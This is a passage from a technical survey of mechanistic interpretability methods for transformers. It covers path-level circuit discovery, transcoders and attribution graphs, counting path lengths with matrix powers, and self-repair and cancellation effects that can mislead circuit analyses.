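3. **Filtering.** Repeat the pruning on a background text, altered so that the skill isn't needed, and on a "self" text that keeps only the last token's influence. Count how often a path survives in the original text but in neither altered version, and keep the paths for which this is common.

The decomposition always gives the right total because the compensation terms contain whatever the other terms miss. In the squaring example, the compensation is the 2 that neither path produces alone. The paths include only the other terms, so they leave out what several inputs produce together. A head followed by the MLP in the same layer counts as one step in this scheme, but adds 2 to the path length as this report measures it.

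Chen and colleagues checked the paths by removing them from the pruned graph and measuring how often the output token stayed the same. The ranges cover six sets of texts.

| Paths removed | Outputs unchanged |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 50 random paths | 46–62% |
| 500 random paths | 18–30% |
| All paths of one skill (325 to 622) | 0–8% |

Removing the skill paths changes more outputs than removing random paths, but removing 500 random paths is enough to change most outputs. The damage also isn't specific to one skill. Removing the paths for any of the in-context learning tasks, in which the model follows examples in the prompt, also changed at least 99% of outputs on texts that only needed information from the previous token.

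Chen and colleagues conclude that simple skills use early layers and that complex skills contain simpler ones. The previous-token skill appeared in layers 0 to 2 and induction in layers 0 to 6. Of the edges in the induction paths, 74% also belonged to the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for circuits that ACDC found without the filtering. But if induction contains the previous-token skill, a high share of the previous-token edges should also appear in the induction paths, and Chen and colleagues don't report that share.

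Pruning edges first makes the search possible. According to an earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), the computation needed to ablate whole paths grows exponentially with their length. Its edge search instead tests 25 terms in each layer against 25 in every earlier layer, which takes 41,250 runs of the model for one text, and three times that with the two altered versions. But if the edge test wrongly removes an edge, every path through it is lost before the filtering begins.

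*Every Component is a Lookup* divides credit backward without such a search. On 100 indirect-object prompts, Chen and colleagues started from the heads in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of cases, had a median rank of 3 or better, and fed the expected input. For example, the heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among inputs to the name movers' queries but tenth among inputs to their keys.

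Credit alone didn't separate the circuit from the rest of the model, because components in the first layer received a lot of it on every prompt, with or without the task. On matched prompts without the task, the known circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the main inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer appeared about as often.

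## Counting path lengths in graphs of learned features

The searches described so far look for individual paths. If a single number describes how much each part of a model influences each later part, matrix multiplication can instead add up all the paths of a given length. The frozen-attention algorithm did something similar for models without MLPs. MLPs complicate this because they put a nonlinear function between one component and the next, so researchers have replaced each MLP with a trained imitation whose parts influence one another linearly.

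### Transcoders

The imitation is called a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but a much wider one. Its hidden units are called features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. For an input x,

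activation of feature i: z_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

output: Σ_i z_i · d_i + a constant

The encoder vector e_i determines what the feature responds to, and the feature writes its decoder vector d_i to the residual stream. A transcoder replaces the original MLP. A sparse autoencoder leaves the MLP in place, so an analyst tracing a path through it still has to deal with all its neurons.

The stream is a sum, so an earlier feature adds a definite amount to a later feature's input at the same token:

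z_early · (d_early · e_late)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second depends only on the weights. If the later feature is at another token, the contribution passes through attention heads, whose weights stay frozen. Dunefsky and colleagues traced paths by starting at one feature, keeping its strongest inputs, and then doing the same for each of those inputs.

Transcoder features are about as readable as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

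### From features to attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to map a model's computation on a single prompt. They call the map an attribution graph and build it like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalization divisors, which stay fixed from then on.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's output plus an error term, which is whatever the transcoder got wrong.
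3. Create a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely next token.
4. Connect two nodes with an edge if one contributes directly to the other's input, and record the size of the contribution.

The error terms make the rebuilt model's output exactly match the original's, though *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that this holds only for the prompt being analyzed. The paper limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

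Each feature's input is now the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant. The nonlinearity has moved inside the node. Ameisen and colleagues use features that pass their input on unchanged above a threshold and write zero below it. As with the ReLU neuron discussed earlier, removing one contributor can therefore reduce the feature's output by more than the size of that contributor's edge. The edges are exact for the recorded run and for changes too small to switch a feature on or off.

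An edge also combines every route from one feature to the other through frozen attention heads and skip connections, which is why Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, a path with n edges passes through n − 1 features and an unknown number of heads. In the rest of this section, path length is the number of edges.

### Separating lengths with matrix powers

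A small language model can use both a short and a long route to the same answer. A joint review by five research groups (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph for Google's Gemma-2 2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One route goes from "Dallas" to features for Texas, then to features that promote "Austin". Others go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

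A simplified version needs only four nodes. The numbers here are invented, and each one is the change in the later node when the earlier node rises by 1:

- "Dallas" to the Texas feature: 2
- Texas feature to the "say Austin" feature: 3
- "say Austin" feature to the "Austin" logit: 0.5
- "Dallas" to the "Austin" logit: 1

Put these numbers in a matrix A, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The rule for multiplying matrices gives

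(A²)_ts = Σ_m A_tm · A_ms

Squaring the matrix of edge weights, A, multiplies the two weights along each route from s to t through one intermediate node m, and adds up the products. A² therefore contains the effects along paths of exactly two edges, A³ those along paths of three, and so on.

| Matrix | Entries that aren't zero | Effect of "Dallas" on the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | The four edges | 1 |
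| A² | "Dallas" to "say Austin": 6; Texas to "Austin" logit: 1.5 | 0 |
| A³ | "Dallas" to "Austin" logit: 3 | 3 |
| A⁴ and higher | None | 0 |
| Sum | | 4 |

The powers run out because edges lead only from earlier nodes to later ones, so no path can go on for ever. That also gives a shortcut to the total. In the product (I − A)(I + A + A² + …), every term except I cancels, which means that the second bracket is the inverse of the first. The sum over all lengths is therefore

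B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

One matrix inversion gives the total effect of every node on every other without listing individual paths. Splitting that total by path length requires computing the powers of the adjacency matrix separately.

### What absolute values do to paths that cancel

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before anyone reads it. To do this, they use the formula for B but change the entries of A. They take the absolute values of the contributions to each node and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

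In the Dallas example, the short, direct route adds 1 to the logit and the long route through the features adds 3, so their shares of the influence are 25% and 75%. If the "say Austin" feature lowered the logit by 3 instead, the combined effect would change from 4 to −2, but the shares would not change.

Routes that cancel can therefore look important. Suppose feature X activates two other features, one of which adds 5 to a logit while the other subtracts 5. Feature Y adds 1 to the same logit directly. Removing X doesn't change the logit and removing Y lowers it by 1, yet X gets 10/11 = 91% of the influence. The paper mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but X would still get 5/6 = 83%.

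Brunello and colleagues' threshold search has the opposite error, since it can drop strong routes because they cancel. Keeping too many routes is the safer mistake when looking for ones to examine more closely. The scores also include information about longer paths. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence through all paths predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the logit did. But a high score means only that a node takes part in large contributions, and the analyst has to check the signed edges to find their sum.

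By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. One graph for a prompt about an acronym had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95% and 55 at the default.

### Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths

The transcoders described so far each approximate one layer's MLP. If a model strengthens the same piece of information in several layers, each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it, and the graph shows a chain of near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. The transcoder then approximates layer ℓ's MLP output by summing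 the contributions of features from layer ℓ and all earlier layers.

The comparison between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders used the average number of edges between the input tokens and the output, weighted by influence. For a prompt about capital cities, the average was 3.7 edges with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one, which means 2.7 and 1.3 features between input and output. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced the whole path with features in layer 1.

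Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to break. If a transcoder misses one feature in a chain of seven, the analyst can't follow the chain back to the input. Error terms also break paths, because they have no incoming edges. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from features or tokens, so it counts even paths that break further back.

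On one example prompt, the two designs had almost the same completeness, 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length can explain most of that gap. If completeness is the fraction of influence that survives each edge, then 0.80^2.3 = 60% survives a path of 2.3 edges in the cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78^3.7 = 40% survives a path of 3.7 edges in the per-layer ones. These lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder scores higher here mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because it explains more of each step.

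By the same arithmetic, the reported average path lengths are probably too low, because they include only influence that reaches an input token, and long paths are more likely to end at an error term first. If 80% of the influence survives each edge, 51% survives three edges and 21% survives seven.

Lindsey and colleagues later confirmed that cross-layer transcoders get higher replacement scores on GPT-2, even when both designs have about the same number of parameters. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that error terms are often so common that researchers cannot trace the important circuits.

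### Whether the original model takes the short path too

A short path in the graph could reflect a short computation in the model. Several layers might each add to the same result without using one another's additions, like one large MLP spread over the layers. A single cross-layer feature would then describe the model better than a chain of features. But the layers might instead work in sequence, each using what the previous one wrote.

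In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph suggests that Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also contains this chain, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it. Such repetition would be useful in the model because the stream grows as each layer adds to it, so early information fades in relative terms unless later layers write it again.

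*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the problem in a small two-layer network whose computation is known. The network's output is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features computed the final answer directly from the four inputs, so a graph built from it would show one step instead of the network's two.

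The training penalty encourages using one early feature instead of several separate ones, because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total of 4. The penalty is smaller for the single feature whether the layers really work in parallel or in sequence.

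The evidence from real language models is weaker because nobody knows their true steps. When Gemma-2 2B recites the MIT software licence, the per-layer graph includes a feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responds to other texts. The cross-layer graph connects early token features almost directly to the answer. The first graph suggests that the model uses general grammar with some memorization, while the second suggests pure memorization, and either could be wrong. Researchers could test this in the original model with the path patching described earlier, by blocking what one layer passes to the next and checking whether the model still recites the licence.

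A replacement model can match the original's outputs perfectly and still miss a step, as the two-layer network shows. Without error terms, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original was very confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with its MLPs replaced, on a different set of prompts.

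A better test is to disturb both models in the same way and compare how their activations change. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after the disturbance, the changes in the original and the rebuilt model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A single edge is therefore more reliable than a long path, because each step adds its own error. When attention is frozen, suppressing a feature and measuring the next one is also nearly certain to confirm a direct edge, since the edge was calculated from the same weights, so effects two or more edges away are more informative.

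A transcoder can also produce a wrong path of the right length. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. When 5% of the training data consisted of one repeated example, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0, the transcoder learned a feature for that example. The feature reads all three inputs and writes to all three outputs, which creates a path from the first input to the second output that doesn't exist in the original layer.

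As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs. This removed the memorized feature in the toy model. Counting paths depends on the derivatives, since the entries of A are derivatives too. He doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models, because neurons that represent several things at once probably add small derivatives that serve no function.

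### Graphs made from neurons

Work from 2026 raises the question of whether researchers need transcoders. Researchers usually object to using a model's own neurons because each one responds to many unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of feature activations, depending on model size.

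The copies are also the features that best match the derivatives of the original MLP. The other features mostly don't match them, and they differ between training runs with different random seeds, which makes paths through several of them doubtful. The problem is likely to be worst near the start of a path, because copies make up at most 33% of the graph's nodes in the early layers, compared with at least 40% in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder.

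Neurons are worse than transcoders in some respects. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, but the MLP outputs were less accurate. At practical levels of sparsity, some transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons. Neurons almost never had a dedicated response to a two-word phrase, whereas transcoder features did for 76% of the phrases tested.

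*ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from neurons, then uses software to group them and describe each group in words. Grouping matters for path length because it hides every edge inside a group. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand and generally want members of a group to promote one another, so a chain of seven Copenhagen features could become a single box. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping with a language model but ignores each feature's layer and the flow of influence between features, so it could put two successive steps in one group if their descriptions were similar.

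Adding nodes can make paths longer. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, now offers graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. The research group OpenMOSS developed these graphs by replacing attention layers with sparse, more readable units, each of which gets its own node. A connection between two tokens that used to be one edge can now be two or more, although the model's computation is the same. Path lengths are therefore comparable only between graphs that use the same kinds of nodes and the same grouping.

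### Reading paths from the weights alone

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the factor d_early · e_late doesn't depend on the prompt, so it could be used to build a single graph for all texts. Such factors are called virtual weights because they are products of the model's real weight matrices. However, thousands or millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the connection has a purpose. Ameisen and colleagues found that even many of the largest positive weights in their 18-layer model connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

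Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how much such weights matter. They trained a one-layer transformer without normalization, replaced its MLP with a transcoder plus an error term, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They then estimated the weights' effectiveness (how much a weight changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises when they remove it).

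The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, but it does little because other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Other large weights are not misleading. For example, the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

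Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The loss at the end of training was about 3.33 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more at every level of pruning. An analyst who ranks paths by the size of their weights will therefore include some that do nothing and miss some that matter.

The risk grows with the length of the path. If the effective 30% were scattered at random, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of three-edge paths would consist entirely of effective weights. Applying the formula for B to all the virtual weights would also add up the other 97%, including paths through features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues scored weights one at a time in a one-layer model, so they didn't measure the effect of removing whole paths.

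Pruning doesn't make the graph readable either, because the remaining 30% is still about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so the researchers doubt that a better ranking would shrink the graph much further. They expect that finding different units for describing the model would help more.

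Even correctly identified paths may not make sense separately. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the top continuation is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model outputs "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly highly on all three paths.

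## How mixing path lengths misleads circuit analyses

A circuit analysis usually gives each component or connection a single score. That score may combine the effects of several paths, so an analyst who treats it as the strength of one path can misjudge what the component does.

### Reading a direct effect as importance

Removing a layer that directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit can lower that logit by less than 0.5. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be larger,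 because removing a layer should also disturb the later layers that use its output.

Ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 promote the top token more strongly. Late MLPs, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The two responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

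In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the logit even rose when they removed a helpful head.

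Self-repair also occurred in heads that had no later component to compensate for them. The cause was the final normalization. If S is its divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the residual stream has a slightly smaller norm without the head. The logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half of the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

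An ablation can also have little effect because other components already do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of each model's five strongest induction heads with averages. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their improvement on repeated text. GPT-2 Large lost the least, and GPT-2 Medium lost only 4.7%. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that later components don't make up for ablated induction heads, but a large model may have many more than five heads that can do the same job.

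Self-repair does less harm to circuit discovery than one might expect from these numbers. Rushing and Nanda point out that an analyst often needs to know only whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effect, it usually remains large enough to identify them. Analysts are most likely to miss borderline components, or to miss components when testing on a narrow set of prompts where self-repair happens to be complete.

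### Repair or a negative path

A negative path that existed before the ablation gives the same measurements as later components reacting to damage, which is what the term "self-repair" suggests. In the toy model from the start of this report, the head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 1, so self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's definition is 1. The two effects differ because the ablation removed both a path of length 1 that contributed 2 and a path of length 2 that contributed −1, not because a later component repaired anything.

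Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps along a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement of the opposite truth, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict, and compared the results with a straight line:

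contribution = baseline + γ · λ

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the directions with negative slopes counterweights. A counterweight opposes the verdict in a normal run and opposes it less as the original signal weakens. A backup that becomes active only when another component fails would instead give a flat line and then a jump. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the results at two further values fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

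These two values lay between the fitted ones, so the test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't prove that it is linear. The researchers chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, and other directions may behave differently. The result carried over to GPT-2 small and prompts with two names. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

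The scale also explains why different kinds of ablation can give different results. If a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, replacing its value with their average, 2, corresponds to λ = 0 and removes the signal. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, beyond the false statement's λ = −1, so it reverses and strengthens the signal that the analyst meant to remove.

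Similar opposition occurs in runs without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that neighbouring layers write to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's update, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled up one layer's update, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A layer's direct effect can therefore include content that the next layer normally removes. But Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the self-repair that other researchers found there.

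Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured counterweights and backups separately. They removed the heads that copy the right name from six Pythia models, and tracked that name's lead over the wrong one. The drop in the lead is

drop = removed direct effect − release − backup − normalization

The table gives values for three of the six models, in logits. Suppression heads normally lower the predicted name's logit, and "release" is how much less they lower it. "Backup" is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLPs. The researchers then prevented these responses by holding selected heads at their normal outputs.

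| Model | Removed direct effect | Drop in lead | Drop with backup heads held | Drop with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the copying heads slightly increased the correct name's lead. Most of the compensation came from the suppression heads, which subtract about 1.1 logits in a normal run of that model but only 0.2 in the largest one. This supports the counterweight account for small models. But holding the backup heads fixed made the damage worse at every model size, so reduced suppression doesn't fully explain the compensation. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether the backup heads' response is linear, so those heads could also be counterweights.

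### Reading a total effect as one mechanism

The copying heads in Pythia-410M have large effects that cancel, so their total effect is close to zero. An analyst who relied on ablation alone would conclude that these heads do nothing.

Near-cancellation causes more trouble when the analyst estimates total effects from gradients. Attribution patching estimates these effects for every component at once, with only two forward passes and one backward pass. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested it on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts in which the model names the country for Barcelona or Beijing, and found that it can miss some of the most important neurons.

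Among the neurons that the method had missed by the widest margins, one had a direct effect 12.2 times its total effect, and another had a direct effect 5.35 times its total effect. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Suppose the second neuron has a total effect of 1. Its direct effect is then 5.35 and its indirect effect is −4.35. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 23%, the estimated total effect falls from 1 to 0. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 9% is enough. Errors of this size are easy to make because the indirect effect passes through softmax and the nonlinear functions in later MLPs.

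Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, as if that layer didn't react.
2. Estimate the effect of every component with this changed gradient.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one.

In a four-layer model, a neuron in layer 1 might have an estimated direct effect of 5.35 that cancels an indirect effect of −5.35 through layer 2. Dropping layer 1 gives an estimate of 0, because it also removes the neuron's output. Dropping layer 2 leaves the direct effect of 5.35. Dropping layer 3 or 4 gives 0, because the two effects still cancel. The final score is 5.35/3 = 1.78. This overestimates the true effect of 1, but it puts the neuron back on the list of components to patch properly.

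GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer. It helps most with a single pair of prompts, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects doesn't explain all the misses. A third neuron that GradDrop recovered had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The method still aims to estimate the total effect. If a component's direct and indirect effects really do cancel, patching the component confirms that its total effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellation could hide further components, although GradDrop may reveal some of them by chance.

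### Joining strong edges into a path that doesn't exist

Many circuit diagrams consist of edges that an algorithm has scored one at a time. In such a diagram, strong edges from A to B and from B to C do not establish that A affects C through B, because the two edges may carry different information.

In an invented example, a French text mentions a colour, and the model should predict "bleu". Head A writes that the text is in French. MLP B reads this and raises the logit of "bleu" by 3. B also reads from the embedding that the current word relates to colour, and writes a signal that only MLP C uses. C then raises the logit of "bleu" by another 4.

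| What the analyst removes | Drop in the logit of "bleu" |
|---|---|
| Edge from A to B | 3 |
| Edge from B to C | 4 |
| Path from A through B and C to the logits | 0 |
| Path from A through B to the logits | 3 |
| Path from the embedding through B and C to the logits | 4 |

The edges from A to B and from B to C are both strong, but what B passes to C doesn't depend on A. The diagram suggests a path of length 3, while the two real paths have length 2. Joining edges in this way makes the computation look deeper than it is. Averaging scores over many prompts can have the same effect if one edge is strong on half of the prompts and the other edge is strong on the rest.

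Path patching detects the mistake because it passes on only the change in B that A caused. Using smaller units also helps, since separate nodes for B's language and colour signals remove the false path from the diagram. But the false path can return if a neuron or learned feature responds to several things.

Gupta and colleagues found a related case in a real model. When they removed the copying heads completely, the backup heads promoted the right name more strongly, which suggests a connection from the copying heads to the backup heads. They then removed the copying heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, leaving it in place for every other component. This time the backup heads hardly changed, or promoted the name slightly less. The signal that triggers them therefore seems to take a longer path, through other components.

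### Stopping at the shortest paths

Direct effects take little compute to measure, so analysts often start with them, but some components have none. For example, a component at an earlier token position affects the prediction only if a later head reads its output. In the circuit that chooses between two names, the heads that detect the repeated name work at an earlier position, so a search based on direct effects would miss them.

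Searches for self-repair may have the same bias. Ahmad and colleagues say that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, and they think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

Measuring only direct effects can miss what neurons do along longer paths. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the neurons' direct effects are negligible, but Gandelsman and colleagues found interpretable effects along paths that pass through a later attention head. The strongest of these effects came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects.

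These second-order effects are also simpler than total effects. A single direction explained 48% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effect across images, compared with 11% for its total effect. The researchers described each neuron's direction as a combination of phrases. One neuron in layer 9 matched phrases about falling snow and extreme weather. Others combined unrelated things, such as yachts and a type of car.

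They tested the descriptions by using them to generate images that CLIP would misclassify. For a pair of classes, they collected words that the relevant neurons wrongly associate with one of the two. A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with the other class, and an image generator drew them. When they tried to make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, descriptions based on second-order effects produced an average of 22.7 successful images out of 100, compared with 6.3 for descriptions based on total effects and 0.3 for randomly chosen neurons. The second-order descriptions worked best for all five pairs of classes, but for the other four pairs only 5 to 8 images in 100 succeeded.

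The second-order effect also omits some paths. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't study how neurons change later queries and keys, so a neuron that determines where a head attends could still look unimportant. They also left out neurons' effects on one another. Including paths one step longer helped in CLIP, but that doesn't show that second-order effects are enough in another model.

### Circuits that recur but don't distinguish tasks

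If a circuit explains how a model performs a task, most of it should recur across examples of that task, and it should differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, choosing between two names and answering science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of nodes kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and once with single MLP neurons. They scored nodes with both EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient version of edge attribution patching, and RelP, which passes credit backwards through the model by fixed rules.

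| Measurement | Heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | MLP neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not task-specific. The neuron circuits were task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one model, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were much like the neuron circuits.

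In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks do general work that every task needs, and that one block can hold many unrelated features. They also consider that this reuse may be a strength of the model rather than a failure of the method.

Path mixing could explain some of the overlap between circuits for different tasks. Suppose that one task uses the paths A–C and B–D, and another uses A–D and B–C. The two tasks use the same four nodes but share no paths. Comparing sets of nodes would show identical circuits, and removing the nodes would damage both tasks equally.

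The low specificity seems to come mainly from many signals sharing each large component, as in the "bleu" example, where two unrelated signals pass through the same MLP. Mixing path lengths can't be the main reason, because neuron circuits were far more specific even though a neuron's score also combines paths of every length and only the size of the unit changed.

Some of the overlap between circuits is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit has about 23 nodes. The circuits EAP-IG found for the two Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and each model has only 26. If the circuits for two tasks each contain 22 of those 26 blocks, they must share at least 18.

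Path mixing may help explain why neuron circuits vary between examples. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation depends strongly on the prompt. A neuron whose effects nearly cancel could therefore rank in the top 10% on one example and far lower on the next. Li and Subramani didn't test this, and a simpler explanation is that different examples need different neurons.

The choice of scoring method also changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP blocks, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

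### When the total effect is the right quantity

The total effect is the relevant number for someone who wants to remove or compress part of a model. Gupta and colleagues stored each weight of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M in only 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead, which is what a user would notice, fell by only 0.54.

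However, the result for one model may not hold for a larger one. In a separate comparison with a better compression method, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, so an engineer who tested only the small model would underestimate the damage to the large one.

Kramár and colleagues also defend using the total effect to find components. A component may matter solely because it prepares information for other components, and its direct effect can't measure that contribution.

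Isolating a path can also cause problems, because it can put the model into a state that no input produces. The table for the Pythia models includes an example from Pythia-2.8B, where Gupta and colleagues removed a direct effect of 0.89. With the backup and suppression heads held at their normal outputs, the lead fell by 1.77, twice as much. Holding the heads switched off the compensation, but it must also have given later components a combination of signals that doesn't normally occur, and their response added to the drop.

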